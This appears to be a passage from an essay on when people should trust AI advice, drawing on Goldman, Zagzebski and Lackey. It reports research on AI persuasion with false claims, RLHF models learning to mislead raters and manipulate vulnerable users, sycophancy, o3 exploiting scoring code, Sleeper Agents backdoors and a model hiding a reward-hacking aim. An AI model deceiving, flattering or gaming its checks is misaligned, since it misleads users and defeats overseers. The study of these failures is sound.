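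People also accept wrong answers they could easily have checked. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

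Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when they were wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people given faulty advice got only about 31% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot still made them more confident. People who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on reasoning rejected more of the wrong answers.

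These participants behaved very differently from those in Trouche's experiments, who read arguments against their own answers and hardly ever switched to a wrong one. This may be because Trouche's participants had already worked out an answer, whereas people with a chatbot can ask it before they start thinking.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that people surrender to AI advice when they would have known the answer as well as when they would have guessed. In five experiments, participants could decline to answer, but they almost never did when they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers. Paying for accuracy helped only partly. The experimenters had made the advice much worse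 than a good AI system's would be, so these results measure how vulnerable people are to bad advice, not how much harm such systems usually do.

### Winning the argument

Goldman allowed a novice to treat doing better in a debate as a sign of expertise, for example when one expert offers a rebuttal to all the rival's evidence and the rival offers none in return. He added, more tentatively, that quick and smooth replies may suggest that a speaker already knows the arguments, but warned that a polished manner can mislead.

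An AI system can produce these signs on almost any subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The debaters had chosen the policies, researched them for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

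The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations, but this did not reliably improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the different groups of people and AI systems.

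Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to persuade by giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This trade-off is not inevitable. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders,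 and others were far less accurate. But a persuader has little reason to avoid false claims if listeners cannot spot them.

These results make superiority in debate weaker evidence, as Goldman's ratio shows. Winning supports a speaker's view only if the speaker is more likely to win when right than when wrong. Suppose that two equally skilled people debate, and the one who is right wins 60% of the time. The ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If an AI wins 90% of its debates against people when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, the ratio is only about 1.06, so a listener learns less from its victory even though it is the better debater.

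The persuasion experiments do not test Goldman's case exactly, because nobody argued against the persuader. Akbir Khan and colleagues came closer in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read, and the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges were right more often when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another AI model rated most convincing. When the debaters are equally skilled, neither has an advantage in persuasion, so the result can depend on the facts.

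That advantage may be smaller when the debaters reason better than the judge but have no extra information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when the debaters were only more capable. The second situation is more like that of people judging a superintelligence.

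### Training on human approval

An AI system can learn to be convincing even if nobody asks it to persuade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. If the raters cannot tell which answers are correct, the training rewards answers that look correct.

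In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long texts or its computer programs. Training the model on human approval made it no better at either task, but people approved 65% of its wrong answers about the texts, up from 41%, and 48% of its faulty programs, up from 30%. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for its answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people used.

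Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond hurried raters. In a paper first released in November 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A tester who met the model as an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

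Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting ratings only after raters have seen a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice. A shop assistant that claims a television has a feature it lacks may please the customer at the time, but not once the customer has taken it home. In their experiments, models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. The method applies the idea behind Goldman's track records to training, and it has the same limit. Raters must be able to recognise a bad outcome, and someone must know or simulate the outcome well enough to show it to them.

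Developers can avoid human raters by using answers that a computer can check, such as mathematical results. Models may then learn to exploit faults in the checker, as o3 did with METR's scoring code.

### Whether to replace one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with advice. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question, not just be added to them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her view applies only if the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out alone.

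The main argument for this view is that deferring makes a novice more accurate. Suppose an authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a novice about 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the authority will be right on 27 of those and the novice on 7. A novice who always defers is right 90% of the time, while one who sticks to their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements is right only 80% of the time. Dietvorst's participants lost money in much the same way.

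The calculation assumes that the novice cannot tell in which disagreements they are right. If the authority makes a simple arithmetic mistake, the novice may have good reason to think that this is one of the 7%. Deferring completely is best only if the novice cannot reliably identify such cases, and the studies of AI advice suggest that people often cannot.

Jennifer Lackey objects in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) that Zagzebski's view leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. If a trusted leader tells followers that some group deserves to suffer, they have already agreed to set aside their own reasons for thinking otherwise. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with other evidence.

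Grundmann, who defends a version of Zagzebski's view, replied in the same year that followers may still use what they know to judge whether someone is an authority at all. An outrageous statement can show that the speaker is not one. This gives followers a defence, but Grundmann thereby concedes much of Lackey's point, since followers are again relying partly on their own reasons to decide what to believe. They may also reject a real authority, because some true statements look outrageous to people who know less. Hill, for example, used Ramanujan's claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12 as evidence against him.

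Philosophers have recently extended this dispute to AI. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that AI systems can count as authorities even if they have no beliefs and do not intend to tell anyone anything. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine (2024) argue that accuracy does not make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. They think only a person and an AI system working together can be the expert. The difference between accuracy and understanding may not matter to someone who just wants the right answer, but it matters when the question is new, because a system can be accurate without understanding. Vafa's model, for example, predicted orbits very well without having learned the law of gravity.

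In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems are authorities but argues that their answers should add to people's own reasons, not replace them. He thinks the usual objections to replacing those reasons are stronger for AI, because its workings are opaque and its failures give few warning signs. His rule is sensible for people who can weigh the evidence well. But if people follow right and wrong advice equally often, weighing each answer separately will make them less accurate than deferring would when the AI is good, and will do little to protect them when it is bad. They may do better to use the AI's record to decide beforehand which kinds of question to defer to it on, and to check its answers to the rest.

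### Ability and goodwill

Lackey's predatory expert may know the subject perfectly well, but is dangerous because of what the expert wants. In an influential 1995 model of trust, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman distinguished between ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Asheley Landrum, Candice Mills and Angie Johnston (2013) found that even preschool children care about more than ability. The children often believed a nice person with no expertise over a mean expert, even on the expert's own subject.

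An agent's results can show its ability without showing goodwill. Winning every game shows that a chess program plays well, and emptying a careful person's bank account shows that a swindler is good at deception. Before acting on an agent's advice, people also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

People may not be able to tell from an AI system's past advice whether it means them well. One financial adviser might want a client to prosper, while another, equally skilled, wants to win the client's confidence and then steal everything. Both will give good advice until the client hands over a large sum. A record of good advice is excellent evidence that the adviser understands finance, but it doesn't help the client work out which adviser they have, because both were equally likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 after nine pieces of good advice, and it would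 still be 1 after nine hundred.

An adviser's behaviour is evidence of goodwill only if a bad adviser would probably have acted differently. If a dishonest adviser would take a bribe half the time and an honest one never would, each refusal doubles the odds that the adviser is honest. But a clever dishonest adviser might recognise the offer as a test and refuse it every time, in which case the refusals would not be evidence of honesty.

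In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained an AI model to write secure computer code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they said it was 2024. Anyone who tested it only with the first date would have seen a good record. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers created the behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that such a model is possible but not how often one would arise by accident.

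Novices can look for motives when they judge human experts. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whose future work depends on giving strong testimony for the defence. He thinks bias is harder for a novice to detect if it affects a whole field, since any other experts the novice asks will share it. People who check one AI system's advice by asking another may have the same problem if both systems learned from similar data and ratings.

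People may also be able to examine an AI system more directly than they can examine a human expert. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting known errors in the automatic system that rated its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The model was not superintelligent and the teams knew that something was wrong, so the task was easier than a real one might be. Still, the successful teams learned about the model's aims from evidence other than its results.

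People need to rely less on an AI system's good intentions when they can check its results. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can use the theorem without trusting whoever wrote it. Advice requires more trust, even when each statement can be checked, because the adviser also chooses what to mention. A financial adviser could prove every statement they make about one fund and never mention a cheaper one.
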